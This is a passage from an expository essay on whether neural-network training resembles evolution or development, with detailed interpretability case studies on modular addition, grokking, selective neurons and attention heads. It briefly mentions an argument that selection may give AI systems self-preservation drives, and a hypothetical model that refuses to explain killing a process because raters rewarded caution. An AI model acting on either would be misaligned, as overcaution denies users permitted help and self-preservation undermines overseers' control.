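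He means that engineers design the learning algorithm, not what goes on inside the trained network. He thinks automated search is the best way to build something like an image classifier, which takes little compute to run but is far too complicated for a person to write. Learning algorithms take a lot of compute to run but rest on fairly simple principles, so he expects people to keep designing them by hand. That expectation is a forecast about AGI, and one can accept his comparison without it.

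*Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) addresses a different forecast, the "sharp left turn", in which AI's abilities jump suddenly. People who expect this jump often cite humanity's rapid rise as a precedent. Pope attributes that rise to the relation between evolution and learning. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a twenty-year generation, while selection takes a single step. Death then wipes out everything the individual has learnt except what culture passes on. Once culture could pass on even a small fraction of that learning, progress became far faster.

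AI developers put most of their computing power into the learning itself, rather than running billions of learning steps, deleting the result and then making one small change to the design. Pope therefore sees no comparable untapped reserve in AI training. His argument also changes what counts as an individual, because he treats people in the ancestral and modern environments as separate training runs. Someone who grows up in a city today learns there, rather than being trained on the savannah and then moved. The figures are rough, since nobody knows how to compare one update in a brain with one step of selection, but the point about separate runs does not depend on them.

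On this view the barrier seems to return. Training changes the weights but not the code, and a new run from scratch starts with new random weights. If engineers discard a network, what it learnt is lost, as an animal's memories are when it dies. But engineers can also carry a network's experience back into the programme. If they see that it was bad at arithmetic, they may put more arithmetic into the next network's training data.

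Engineers try changes that they expect to help, so the variation is not blind. The population is also unusual, because engineers choose a large model's design mainly by testing smaller models. OpenAI's report on GPT-4, which Pope quotes, explains that extensive tuning is not feasible for very large training runs, and that the company predicted some aspects of GPT-4's performance from models trained with 1,000 to 10,000 times less computing power.

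Another difficulty is that the code specifies very little. A foal can stand and walk within hours of birth, but a network with random weights can do almost nothing useful. Engineers could train the same code on chess games or on French novels and get two networks with hardly any abilities in common, and the code would not explain the difference. In Mayr's terms, the code is an extremely open programme, much more open than that of a goose, which inherits a readiness to follow the first thing that moves.

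Trained networks also differ from adult animals, which keep learning. Byrnes points out that people use what they learnt in the first few seconds of thinking about a problem in the next few, and that without this they would be like amnesiacs. The weights of a network such as GPT-3 stop changing when training ends, so it doesn't do this kind of learning in its adulthood.

### Tinbergen's questions about machines

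*Machine behaviour* (Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues, 2019), the best-known attempt to apply Tinbergen's four questions to machines, also puts training under development. It follows the usual classification in treating development as proximate. The paper proposes that scientists study AI systems much as they study animals, by observation and experiment as well as by looking at the code.

They use "development" to mean everything by which a type of machine acquires its behaviour, including training on labelled examples and the machine's own experience. A trading program, for example, may learn peculiar short-term strategies from how the market responds to it. A machine's function consists of the consequences that make it persist or become more common, mostly through the success of the companies and other institutions that use it. Its evolution is the history of incentives, market forces and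 reused designs. For instance, an algorithm may use some features of its input and ignore others simply because those features mattered in an early application that succeeded.

Rahwan and colleagues agree with Byrnes that training is development, but they disagree about where development starts. They include an engineer's choice of learning rate (the step size) or of how to wire a network, whereas Byrnes treats the engineers who write the code as the counterpart of evolution.

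He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) adapt the four questions for interpretability, the study of how a network's internal workings produce its behaviour. They note that the field already studies mechanism as standard. They count the training data, the architecture and other engineering methods as development, along with changes over the network's "lifetime" such as in-context learning. Evolution again means market forces and other social and technical trends.

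But they do not always treat training as development, as they do in their list. A little later they call another group's approach "evolutionary". That approach explains a language model's behaviour by the next-word prediction it was trained on. They add that humans have a very different evolutionary past, which suggests that they now see training as something like an evolutionary past. The inconsistency is understandable, because training is a long history compared with a conversation but a single lifetime compared with decades of research on architectures.

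### Placements that change with the stage

The mixed view draws on both comparisons. Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding members, gave a version of it in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He described pretraining as a crude substitute for evolution, one that provides a starting point for later learning. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's Podcast With Andrej Karpathy*, Patel objected that evolution gives us an algorithm for finding knowledge, not the knowledge itself.

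The objection is fair for facts. A language model learns the name of the capital of France in pretraining, and no animal inherits that. But the foal inherits more than an ability to learn, and pretraining also produces some ability to learn from examples in the input. The difference may be mainly in how much of the result is an ability to learn.

The barrier between learning and inheritance is harder to find in a network. When a goose learns whom to follow, its genes stay the same. Reinforcement learning after pretraining usually changes the weights that pretraining set, so the network no longer contains the programme it supposedly inherited. But if developers keep the pretrained checkpoint and start several later runs from it, the comparison with inheritance works quite well. The resulting networks are rather like siblings with identical genes, and what one of them learns does not reach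 the others.

A succession of models looks more like a population, since companies' models compete and developers copy the successful ones. Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will act on AI systems and give them drives such as self-preservation. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Friederich, examines this argument. But models don't inherit characteristics the way animals do. As Rahwan and colleagues point out, an animal typically gets its genes from two parents in one event, while a software update can take a change acquired by one driverless car and spread it at once to millions of others already on the road.

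AI developers also intervene much more often than anything did in human history. *A Lens on the Sharp Left Turn* recounts Byrnes's later suggestion to replace evolution in the comparison with "Ev", a designer who sets up humanity's initial conditions and then leaves for 100,000 years. AI developers, by contrast, can inspect a network at every checkpoint and stop the run if they don't like what they see.

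### A model that refuses

Suppose a user asks a language model how to make a nerve agent, and the model refuses. The table gives plausible answers to Tinbergen's questions about the refusal for a typical model. In the mixed view shown there, pretraining counts as evolution and reinforcement learning as part of the model's life.

| Question | Training as evolution | Training as development | Mixed view |
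|---|---|---|---|
| Causation | The words of the request, passing through the weights, make a refusal probable | The same | The same |
| Development | Earlier messages, such as one about a grudge, made a refusal more likely | Pretraining supplied examples of people refusing, and reinforcement learning rewarded refusals | Reinforcement learning rewarded refusals, and earlier messages made one more likely |
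| Survival value | Refusing such requests earned more reward | Refusals protect the company from scandal, so it keeps the recipe | Predicting refusals lowered the loss in pretraining, and refusals protect the company |
| Evolution (history) | Over many steps, the weights changed until the model refused | Developers worked out the recipe on earlier models and reused it | Pretraining made refusals possible, and the recipe came from earlier models |

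Only the answer about causation stays the same. The other answers draw on the same set of events, including the pretraining, the rewards, the company's decisions and the conversation, but differ in which question each event is used to answer. Much of the disagreement about placement is therefore about labels.

Survival value is an exception. Suppose a programmer asks the same model how to kill a process, which means stopping a running program, and the model refuses that too. If its raters tended to reward caution, the refusal may have earned reward in training, which would give it a function if training is evolution. If training is development, the refusal has a function only if it helps the model to spread, and it probably does the opposite, because such refusals annoy customers. Anyone who explains a behaviour by its usefulness has to say whether it was useful for getting reward or useful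 to the company.

### What does not depend on the placement

How the model produces a refusal is a different question from how it came to do so, whether one compares training to evolution or to development. A researcher might find the units responsible, switch them off and see the refusals stop, without learning whether the refusals came from the pretraining text or from the raters. A developer with a complete record of the rewards might know that the raters were responsible but not which units are involved.

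Mayr allowed explanations to ignore the process of construction, but explanations of trained networks cannot, whether training corresponds to evolution, development or a mixture of the two. If training is evolution, the process of construction is the ultimate cause. The errors a network makes help determine the next change to its weights, so it is not enough to say that the objective favoured the result. If training is development, the code specifies so little that an explanation without development would omit nearly everything a particular network can do. The mixed view has both problems, at different stages.

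Suppose two networks have the same code, starting weights and pretraining. One answers questions about picking locks and the other refuses them, because the companies gave their raters different instructions. If we ask Scholl and Pigliucci's ultimate question about these networks instead of two populations of birds, the answer lies in their training, even for someone who regards training as development and therefore classifies it as a proximate cause. This is a good reason to define ultimate causes by what gave a system its present parts, as this account does, rather than by which biological process training resembles more.

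## Both explanations worked out for a network that adds numbers

Researchers have come closest to explaining both how a network computes its answers and why training produced that computation by studying small networks that learn addition modulo a prime number. In this kind of addition, numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock, where five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. Modulo 23, the numbers run from 0 to 22, and 22 plus 3 is 2. There are only 23 × 23 = 529 pairs of numbers to add, so researchers can test a network on every possible input.

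He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, used this task to train a network with a single layer of 512 neurons between input and output. (They are not the He and colleagues who adapted Tinbergen's questions.) Each neuron has 23 input weights, one for each number on the dial, and 23 output weights, one for each possible answer. Given x and y, the neuron adds its input weights for x and y, replaces the total with zero if it is negative, and multiplies the result by each of its output weights. For each answer, the network adds up these products across all the neurons to get a score, then turns the 23 scores into probabilities.

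### How the network adds

The 23,552 weights start out random. After training, if one plots a neuron's weights against the numbers 0 to 22, they trace two waves:

input weight for j = α cos(ωj + φ)

output weight for j = β cos(ωj + ψ)

Here α and β are the heights of the waves, and the phases φ and ψ shift them sideways. The frequency is ω = 2πk/23, so the wave completes k cycles over the 23 numbers. There are 11 possible frequencies, because waves with k above 11 match earlier ones at whole numbers. Any list of 23 numbers is the sum of a constant and 11 such waves, so a neuron with random weights contains all of them. In a trained neuron, one wave has nearly all the strength. Researchers call these waves Fourier features. He et al. also found that each neuron's output phase is twice its input phase, so ψ = 2φ.

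To see why such a network adds, it is easiest to suppose that each neuron squares its total. With α = β = 1, the total is

cos(ωx + φ) + cos(ωy + φ) = 2 cos(ω(x − y)/2) cos(ω(x + y)/2 + φ)

and its square is

2 cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [1 + cos(ω(x + y) + 2φ)]

The neuron multiplies this by its output weight for the answer z, which is cos(ωz + 2φ). The usual rule for products of cosines then gives its contribution to the score of z:

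cos²(ω(x − y)/2) × [cos(ω(x + y − z)) + 2 cos(ωz + 2φ) + cos(ω(x + y + z) + 4φ)]

The first term in the square brackets is largest when z is the right answer, whatever the neuron's phase. The phase drops out of this term only because ψ = 2φ. The other two terms still contain φ, so they are largest for different answers in neurons with different phases. If the phases of the neurons at one frequency are evenly spread, these terms add up to zero across those neurons.

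Three neurons are enough to show this. Suppose they all have k = 1, their phases are 0°, 60° and 120°, and the network has to add 22 and 3.

| Phase φ | Total | Square | Contribution to answer 0 | Contribution to answer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.645 | 2.708 | 2.708 | 2.313 |
| 60° | 0.423 | 0.179 | −0.090 | −0.157 |
| 120° | −1.222 | 1.493 | −0.747 | 0.034 |
| Sum | | | 1.871 | 2.190 |

On its own, the first neuron gives its highest score to 0 for this pair and every other, because the inputs only change how far 0 scores above the other answers. Together, the three neurons give the highest score to 2, the right answer, but the wrong answers 1 and 3 are close behind at 2.109 each.

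Adding the other frequencies widens the gap between the right answer's score and the rest. With three such neurons at each of the 11 frequencies, or 33 in all, the 11 waves peak together at the right answer and largely cancel at most others. The right answer then scores 15.75, and 20 of the wrong ones score −1.5. The other two wrong answers, 21 and 6, score 7.125. These are 22 + 22 and 3 + 3 on the dial, where the factor cos²(ω(x − y)/2) keeps the waves from fully cancelling. The right answer still gets a probability above 99.9 per cent. He and colleagues prove that the scores follow this pattern for any odd prime.

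Their trained network sets negative totals to zero rather than squaring them. When they swapped in squaring after training, without changing any weights, the network still got every pair right. When they left the totals unaltered or cubed them, accuracy fell to about 4 per cent, the same as guessing. This is because setting negative totals to zero is equivalent to adding half the total to half its absolute value. The first term cancels across the spread of phases, and the second has much the same effect as squaring.

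He and colleagues also tested the cancellation directly, in networks of 128 neurons whose waves they set by hand. The loss was practically zero with all the frequencies and a full range of phases, and averaged 1.64 with only one frequency. When they prevented the cancellation by confining the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than the 3.14 that results from giving every answer the same probability.

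Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, had already recovered much of this mechanism from a different network. It was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, that added modulo 113. It relied on only five of its 56 possible frequencies. Removing any one of the five from its output raised the loss sharply, and removing everything else lowered the loss by 70 per cent. The paper by He and colleagues adds an exact account of how the neurons' contributions combine, and explains how training leads to them.

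### Why waves at all

A network can reproduce the whole addition table without waves. In *Feature emergence via margin maximization*, Morwani, Edelman and colleagues (2023) construct one that does, then ask why training does not produce such a network. They base their explanation on the margin, the gap between the score of the right answer and that of the best wrong one, measured for the pair of numbers where the gap is smallest. Scaling up all the weights can widen this gap, so they compare networks whose weights have the same overall size. They prove that if neurons square their totals and there are at least 4(p − 1) of them (88 when p = 23), every network with the widest possible margin has exactly one frequency per neuron and uses every frequency in at least one neuron.

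Roughly, each frequency adds to a neuron's average margin the product of its strengths in the weights for x, the weights for y and the output weights. The limit on overall size caps the sum of the squares of these strengths. If the cap is 1 and the neuron uses only one frequency, each strength is 1/√3 and the product is about 0.19. If the neuron uses two frequencies equally, each strength is 1/√6 and the two products add up to only 0.14, so using one frequency gives a larger margin. By the same argument, the output phase must equal the sum of the two input phases, which is 2φ when x and y share the same weights.

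It is less certain that the margin explains what training does. A theorem shows that as the penalty for large weights shrinks towards zero, the networks with the lowest combined loss and penalty approach the widest margin. But the theorem describes the best possible networks, which gradient descent may not find. Morwani and colleagues also assume an unusual measure of weight size and training on the complete table. When they trained a more ordinary network, its neurons had around 90 per cent of their strength in one frequency, which is close to the prediction. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026) add in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features* that the result does not show when the structure forms.

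*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) starts from the data instead. In an addition table, each row is the row above shifted by one place. While the weights are small, these shifts largely determine the gradient. A shift turns a wave into another wave of the same frequency, so the change in each frequency's strength depends only on the weights at that frequency. Wang and colleagues therefore derive what He and colleagues had assumed, that waves are the right way to describe the weights.

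Their derivation also makes a prediction for XOR, an operation that compares two binary numbers and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. Its table has a different symmetry from addition's, and the theory predicts that the weights will form Hadamard patterns, which jump between two values, instead of waves. Wang and colleagues trained a network on XOR and found these patterns. This seems stronger evidence for the theory than finding waves in addition again, because researchers knew about those waves before they had a theory of them.

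### Why this neuron has this frequency

Neither argument explains why a particular neuron ends up with frequency 3 rather than 7, which is a contrastive question of the kind that Scholl and Pigliucci recommend. Everything in the task treats the frequencies alike, so the answer has to lie in the random weights at the start. Let D = 2φ − ψ be the misalignment between a frequency's input and output phases. With time in units that absorb a constant factor, each frequency in each neuron obeys

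dα/dt = 2αβ cos D

dβ/dt = α² cos D

dD/dt = −(4β + α²/β) sin D

as long as the weights are small. He and colleagues derived these equations for neurons that square their totals. The third drives D towards zero, so the doubled phase that addition needs is also where training takes the phases. The first two make a frequency grow faster the larger and better aligned it already is. At a misalignment of 60° it grows half as fast as an aligned frequency of the same size, and beyond 90° it shrinks until its phases have turned far enough.

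A frequency that starts slightly larger than another soon becomes much larger. Suppose two perfectly aligned frequencies in the same neuron both have α = √2β, with β starting at 0.002 for one and 0.001 for the other. After 240 units of time, the first β has reached 0.05 and the second only 0.0019, so the ratio between them has grown from 2 to 26. If all the frequencies start at the same size, He and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the one with the smallest misalignment comes to dominate. They call this a lottery ticket mechanism because the random starting weights determine the outcome. No frequency appears in another's equations, so the dominant one outgrows the others without suppressing them.

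Wang and colleagues tested equations of this type by starting a real network and a simplified model from identical weights. They used addition modulo 7 and 50 neurons, about half of which developed a dominant frequency. The simplified model predicted the correct frequency for 93 per cent of those neurons. Guessing among the three possible frequencies would have been right about a third of the time, so this is a good result, though on a very small problem.

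*Survival of the Fittest Representation* (Ding, Guo and colleagues, 2024) had already studied competition between frequencies. Its networks learned addition modulo 59 and first turned each number into a list of 128 adjustable values, which all the neurons shared. Of the 29 possible frequencies, three to five usually survived. The stronger a frequency was at the start, the more often it survived, with a correlation of 0.85. When Ding and colleagues made one frequency much stronger than the rest before training, it survived nearly every time, and when they made it much weaker, it rarely did. These interventions show that initial strength is a cause of survival and not merely a sign of it. It is not the only cause, since frequencies that started near zero sometimes recovered.

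More frequencies survived when Ding and colleagues made the lists longer. This may partly explain why Nanda's transformer, whose lists also had 128 values, kept five frequencies while He's network used all 11. Ding and colleagues compare the frequencies to species competing for resources. In one respect this comparison works better than calling training as a whole evolution, because the variants actually exist side by side. But a frequency only grows or shrinks and leaves no offspring.

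### Why generalisation comes late

The networks of He and colleagues discussed so far trained on all 529 pairs. If researchers hold some pairs back, a network often gets every training pair right long before it gets the held-out pairs right. Power and colleagues reported this in 2022 and called it grokking. The usual recipe adds weight decay to gradient descent, so each step also shrinks every weight by a small fraction equal to the step size times the decay coefficient.

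He and colleagues used a weight decay of 2.0. With the step size of 0.0001 from their main experiments, this removes 0.02 per cent of each weight per step. Without gradient updates to maintain it, a weight would halve in about 3,500 steps.

The network trained on three quarters of the pairs and went through three stages. In the first, it memorises the training pairs. It also gets about 70 per cent of the held-back pairs right, but only because it treats 3 + 22 and 22 + 3 as the same input. When it has seen neither order, it fails. In most neurons one frequency is already the strongest, but there is a lot of noise in the other frequencies. In the second stage, the leading frequencies keep growing while weight decay prunes the rest, and the loss on held-back pairs drops sharply. The third stage begins after about 10,000 steps, when the training loss is so low that its gradient has little effect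 on the weights. Weight decay then slowly removes the remaining noise, and accuracy rises to 100 per cent.

Nanda and colleagues had found a similar sequence in their transformer. They removed its five key frequencies from the output at successive checkpoints and measured how much the training loss rose. The increase began to grow after about 1,400 passes through the data, when the network still failed on new pairs. Its performance on new pairs improved suddenly only after about 9,400 passes, and it had built most of the mechanism before then.

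*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) reports a more striking case, in networks that had failed to generalise because of wrong labels. These networks got 0.40 per cent of answers right. The researchers then read off the phases of the networks' neurons and built idealised networks from tidy waves with the same phases, which scored 95.8 per cent. Only the phases came from the trained networks, but the phases are what make the right answer stand out.

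Nanda and colleagues suggest that weight decay favours the waves over the memorised answers because the waves need smaller weights. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, Varma and colleagues turned this idea into predictions. One, which experiments confirmed, was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising when it trains further on too little data.

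Wang and colleagues varied the decay in networks that added modulo 113, with random labels on a tenth of the training pairs. Their scale for decay differs from that of He and colleagues, so only the order matters:

- With no decay, the network memorised every training pair, including the wrong ones, and failed on all new pairs.
- With a decay of 0.0001, it still memorised the wrong labels but got nearly all new pairs right.
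- With a decay of 0.0005, it got new pairs right and no longer reproduced the wrong labels.
- With a decay of 0.001, it could not learn the task.

In their theory, a neuron grows only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly before decay suppresses it. Above a certain strength of decay, no frequency does, so no neuron grows.

The size of the initial weights also affects the delay. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan cite a result for certain networks with large initial weights and weak decay, in which the delay grows as log(initial size)/decay, so halving the decay should roughly double the delay. The delay does not always occur. Nanda and colleagues saw the gap between training and test results disappear when they supplied enough data. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026), the range of network sizes that reliably showed a delay narrowed as the prime grew, and for the primes 193,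 197 and 199, no size tested showed a delay in every one of the ten runs.

### How far each explanation goes alone

The explanation of how the network adds doesn't mention training. Nobody trained the 33-neuron network above, but it adds by the same mechanism, and the same equations explain it. The finished weights are enough to work out what would happen if someone removed a frequency or replaced the zeroing of negative totals with squaring.

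Knowing the finished mechanism is not enough to predict what another training run would produce. One also needs the growth equations and the role of weight decay. For example, a frequency strengthened before training will probably survive, and a network trained without weight decay will probably memorise. If the task is XOR instead of addition, the network learns Hadamard patterns instead of waves.

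The dependence is unequal, however. Nanda and colleagues could follow the mechanism's growth only because they had first worked out which frequencies the finished network used. They would have learned little from the training loss. In one experiment by Kumar and Sankaranarayanan, accuracy on new pairs rose from zero to over 90 per cent in all 20 runs while the training loss varied by less than 8 per cent. Their training method makes such hidden progress easier because it takes steps of a fixed length even when the gradient is tiny, but anyone watching only the loss would still have missed it.

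### From 23 numbers to a language model

Parts of the mechanism also appear in language models. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers on a helix, a curve that circles as it climbs. They propose that the models add two numbers by combining their helices into the helix for the answer, and experiments that altered these representations supported this. The models need more than clock arithmetic, since ordinary sums do not start again at 23. *Close enough?* (2026), a study of multiplication errors, describes earlier work in which some layers of a model use slow waves to estimate the size of the answer, while others use fast waves for the modular part.

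The explanation of why training produces waves is harder to apply to language models. It relies on a complete and perfectly symmetrical addition table, small initial weights and a network that does nothing but add. A language model trains on sums scattered through ordinary text, along with everything else in that text. Late generalisation also happens differently in language models. *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) finds that they memorise different groups of examples at different times and improve on related tests later, group by group. There is no single moment when a model has memorised most of its data and then generalises.

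Both explanations are hard to extend to larger networks. Nanda and colleagues needed much manual work to take apart one mechanism in a one-layer network, and their measures of progress apply only to that task. Researchers can now partly explain how a language model adds, but in these studies they do not derive its waves from its training text the way Wang and colleagues derive waves from the addition table.

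## Whether a mechanism can be explained without its training history

According to the autonomy claim, a complete proximate explanation of a network does not need its training history. The explanation of how the 33-neuron network adds, for example, did not mention training. A network's weights and input fix its output, so two networks with the same architecture and weights behave identically, even if one was trained for months and somebody typed in the other's weights by hand. Anyone who understood what the weights compute could predict how the network would respond to any input, or to the loss of any part, without knowing how the weights got their values.

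Much interpretability research assumes that a mechanism can be explained without its training history. Researchers find a pattern in a trained network and propose a function for it. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, criticised this habit in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. She argues that researchers are far from understanding a network's weights, though she does not dispute that the weights determine its outputs. Researchers therefore have to guess what a part is for, and a satisfying guess can be wrong. For example, Europeans thought for centuries that a bird felt honoured to have a cuckoo's egg in its nest. They realised the bird was being tricked only after they considered how cuckoos had evolved.

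Saphra thinks two kinds of structure are especially easy to misread. A vestige, like the human tailbone, had a use earlier in training but has lost it. A side effect never had a use and arose as a by-product of something that did. Either can look like a working part to someone who sees only the final weights.

The usual check is ablation, which means disabling a part, for instance by setting its output to zero, and measuring how much worse the network does. Saphra does not think this is enough. In a 2025 Quanta Magazine interview, *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves*, she imagines a neuron whose removal makes a model bad at French. The neuron may just interact strongly with the rest of the network, so that removing it does damage for reasons that have little to do with French.

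### Neurons that respond to one class

Her main example comes from networks that classify photographs. Some of their neurons respond strongly to a single class, such as cats, and it is natural to suppose that the network uses them to recognise cats. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured this selectivity as

SI = (m − r) / (m + r)

where m is the neuron's average response to its favourite class and r is its average response to all the others. A neuron that averages 6 for cats and 2 for everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. If it responds only to cats, its selectivity is 1.

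Leavitt and Morcos wanted to know whether a network has to learn such neurons, which ablation cannot show, because it takes a neuron out of a network that developed with the neuron in place. They changed the training objective instead:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

When α is negative, selectivity adds to the loss, so gradient descent reduces selectivity. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs, this raised accuracy on new images by more than 2 per cent. On CIFAR10, another collection, a network could lose 60 per cent of its selectivity with no effect on accuracy, and when it lost nearly all of it, accuracy fell by about 2 per cent. Increasing selectivity made every network perform worse.

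To investigate why networks develop class-selective neurons, Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, followed a larger network through 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply during the first epoch. It then fell quickly over the next few epochs in the early and middle layers, though not to zero, and stayed high in the last layers. Ablating the most selective neurons in the early and middle layers generally did more harm in the first epochs than later.

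Ranadive and colleagues also suppressed selectivity in those layers, starting at different points in training. Strong suppression (α = −20) from the beginning made the final network clearly less accurate, but when the same suppression began after one to five epochs, the network did almost as well as one trained without suppression. They concluded that the selective neurons in a finished network are a vestige of the first epoch, when they are necessary for training.

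Saying that a network "needs" selectivity seems a little strong. A network whose selectivity was suppressed for only the first few epochs slowly recovered, over more than 20 further epochs. So a network can do without selectivity either at the start or for the rest of training, and lasting harm comes from suppressing it throughout. Mild suppression (α = −1) made little difference whenever it began. At every epoch, removing neurons at random from the early and middle layers did more damage than removing the most selective ones.

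This last result also holds for the finished network, which matters for Saphra's argument. Ranadive and colleagues report that ablation at the end of training is enough to show that the most selective neurons in these layers matter less than random ones, as earlier researchers had found. In the last layers, the same test shows that the most selective neurons matter more than random ones. Researchers could therefore identify the selective neurons that matter little without the training history, but they needed the history to explain why a network contains them.

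### Attention to grammar

Transformers contain attention heads, components that calculate how much the processing of each word should draw on every other word. In BERT, a model trained to fill in hidden words, some heads specialise in grammatical relations. To fill in "nests" in "The bird builds ugly nests", one head may draw on the verb "builds" and another on the adjective "ugly".

One group of researchers observed grammatical attention heads in trained models, and another found that pruning these heads hurt performance more than pruning others. But Saphra's *The Parable of the Prinia's Egg* describes a comparison of 25 separately trained models in which the models with more grammatical attention were no better at grammar.

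In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv, Saphra and colleagues (2023) studied how models changed during training. Attention between grammatically related words appeared abruptly at around 20,000 steps. Soon afterwards the models improved sharply on BLiMP, a test made up of pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. A model scores a point when it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability. To find out whether the attention led to the improvement, the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised or rewarded that attention. The table gives averages over three runs after 100,000 steps.

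| Grammatical attention | Loss | BLiMP score |
|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 0.74 |
| Rewarded throughout | 2.39 | 0.74 |
| Penalised throughout | 2.02 | 0.67 |
| Penalised for the first 3,000 steps only | 1.75 | 0.75 |

Rewarding grammatical attention made both the attention and the improvement in grammar appear earlier, but left the final model worse at filling in words. Penalising it throughout training prevented the sudden improvement in grammar. Penalising it only briefly at the start slightly lowered the loss, though this advantage faded with longer training. Chen and colleagues suggest that during the brief penalty the network learned other patterns that normally compete with grammatical attention.

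They call the attention necessary for handling complex grammar. It clearly helps, but the penalised models still kept about 70 per cent of the usual gain over guessing, which would score 0.5 on BLiMP. The penalty stayed on until the end, so these models lacked grammatical attention both during learning and during the test, and the score alone does not show which of the two lowered it. The early rise in attention was followed by an early jump in grammatical ability, which is better evidence that the attention leads to the ability during learning.

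In other runs Chen and colleagues lifted the penalty later. If the penalty had lasted too long, the sudden rise in grammatical attention never came, even after they lifted it. Model quality suffered only moderately, and most when they lifted the penalty in the middle of an early transition, at roughly 6,000 steps. Two finished networks could thus differ in their attention heads because of a penalty that no longer applied to either, and the final weights would show the difference but not its cause.

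### Removing heads at successive checkpoints

Researchers can also combine ablation with training history. Rivière and Trott (*Start Making Sense(s)*, 2025) studied how language models separate the meanings of a word like "lamb", which is food in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". They compared how models in the Pythia family, which has public checkpoints, represented a word in two sentences with people's ratings of how closely the two uses were related. The smallest model, with 14 million weights, accounted for 15 per cent of the variation in the ratings, and one with 410 million accounted for 52 per cent.

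In the small model, two heads in the third layer began attending to the adjective at about the time the model began to separate meanings. Rivière and Trott disabled these heads at each of 154 checkpoints and, as a control, disabled two other heads in the same layer. Before about step 1,000, disabling the chosen heads made little difference, as expected, since the model could not yet do the task. Over training as a whole, the model kept about 21 percentage points less of its normal performance without the chosen heads than without the control heads.

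One of the two heads mattered more early in training and the other mattered more later, a change that Rivière and Trott call "passing the baton". Someone who examined only the last checkpoint would learn which head matters more at the end of training, but not that the other had mattered more earlier.

Rivière and Trott found that removing the six most promising heads from the larger model had a tiny effect on average and none that they could detect in the layer that performed best. They think several heads do overlapping work there. In *How a model got its weights*, an essay that defends the study of training, Trott also cautions that a head that helps separate meanings is not necessarily a "disambiguation head". When the sentence had "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two heads in the small model attended mainly to "of", because it was mostly following the preceding word, whatever that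 was. Changing the sentence revealed this, and the same test can be run on a finished model without earlier checkpoints.

Ablating components at successive checkpoints will probably miss a mechanism that starts forming before the ability appears. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tracks which components an open model with about a billion weights uses for several tasks at ten checkpoints. For most of training, the model performed close to chance on three of the tasks, so removing components could do little measurable harm. Its accuracy at addition rose from 2 to 37 per cent only in the final phase.

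### What the finished network can show

Defenders of the autonomy claim can answer that Saphra's examples call for better experiments on the finished network. Suppose that a part left over from early training adds 5 to the score of the right answer, and a part that formed later subtracts 5. Removing only the older part will cause errors, so that part will look essential. Removing both changes nothing, which shows that they cancel each other out. Chen and colleagues raise this kind of entanglement as a reason to distrust ablation, but it exists in the present weights, and experiments on those weights can uncover it.

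Researchers can also look for redundancy using only the finished model. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for the circuits, or sets of connected components, that models use to represent whether a noun refers to something living. After finding a circuit, the researchers removed it and ran the search again to check for a backup that could take over. They found no strong, compact backup. One that their method cannot detect might still exist, but looking for it would also require only the finished model.

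Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, draw on neuroscience to set out principles for such work. A zebra finch's singing breaks down at once when scientists briefly silence a certain brain region, but the bird recovers if they permanently destroy that region. Language models can also partly compensate for a missing head, so the damage from an ablation depends on both what the part does and how the rest of the system responds. Hu and colleagues advise researchers to state what operation a part performs and predict which later quantities should and should not change when they disturb it. Most of this can be done without training checkpoints, although they also recommend asking which features of a mechanism stay the same across training runs and conditions.

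Saphra concedes in the Gradient essay that a static network is enough to establish that a neuron responds to some property, or that some information is accessible inside the model, just as even ancient people could tell that eyes see and hearts pump blood. She also says that watching training cannot replace experiments, because causal claims require interventions.

The harder problem for the defenders is that a part that is idle on every tested input may be active on others. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) describes 270 small transformers trained to classify strings of brackets. Every training string was either properly nested, like "(())", or had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets, so a network could succeed by checking the nesting or by counting. All 270 reached at least 99 per cent accuracy on the kinds of string used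 in training. But on strings like "())(", which have equal numbers of each bracket in the wrong order, the networks gave different answers from one another.

A few networks did neither, and judged an unfamiliar string only by whether it began with an opening bracket. They could not have used this shortcut on familiar strings, where it is right only about three quarters of the time. Similar networks had gone through a phase of using it on unfamiliar strings earlier in training, so Li and colleagues suspect that it comes from a vestigial circuit that the network suppresses on familiar input. They did not locate the circuit. In a separate test, they disrupted the attention patterns in every head. This reduced accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 per cent on average but changed the judgements on unfamiliar ones considerably. They conclude that an ablation with no effect is weak evidence that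 a part does nothing.

This limits the claim that a part is idle, and is a reason to state which inputs the claim covers. The finished network may still contain the answer, however. Li and colleagues discovered the odd behaviour by giving finished networks new strings, and the earlier checkpoints suggested where it had come from.

### History as evidence and history as explanation

A network's training history may be part of the explanation of a mechanism, or it may only help researchers find the explanation. Similarly, a doctor may ask about an old fracture to find out why a knee will not bend. The fracture is evidence about the knee, but the present shape of the bone stops it from bending, and a knee that had been that shape from birth would not bend either.

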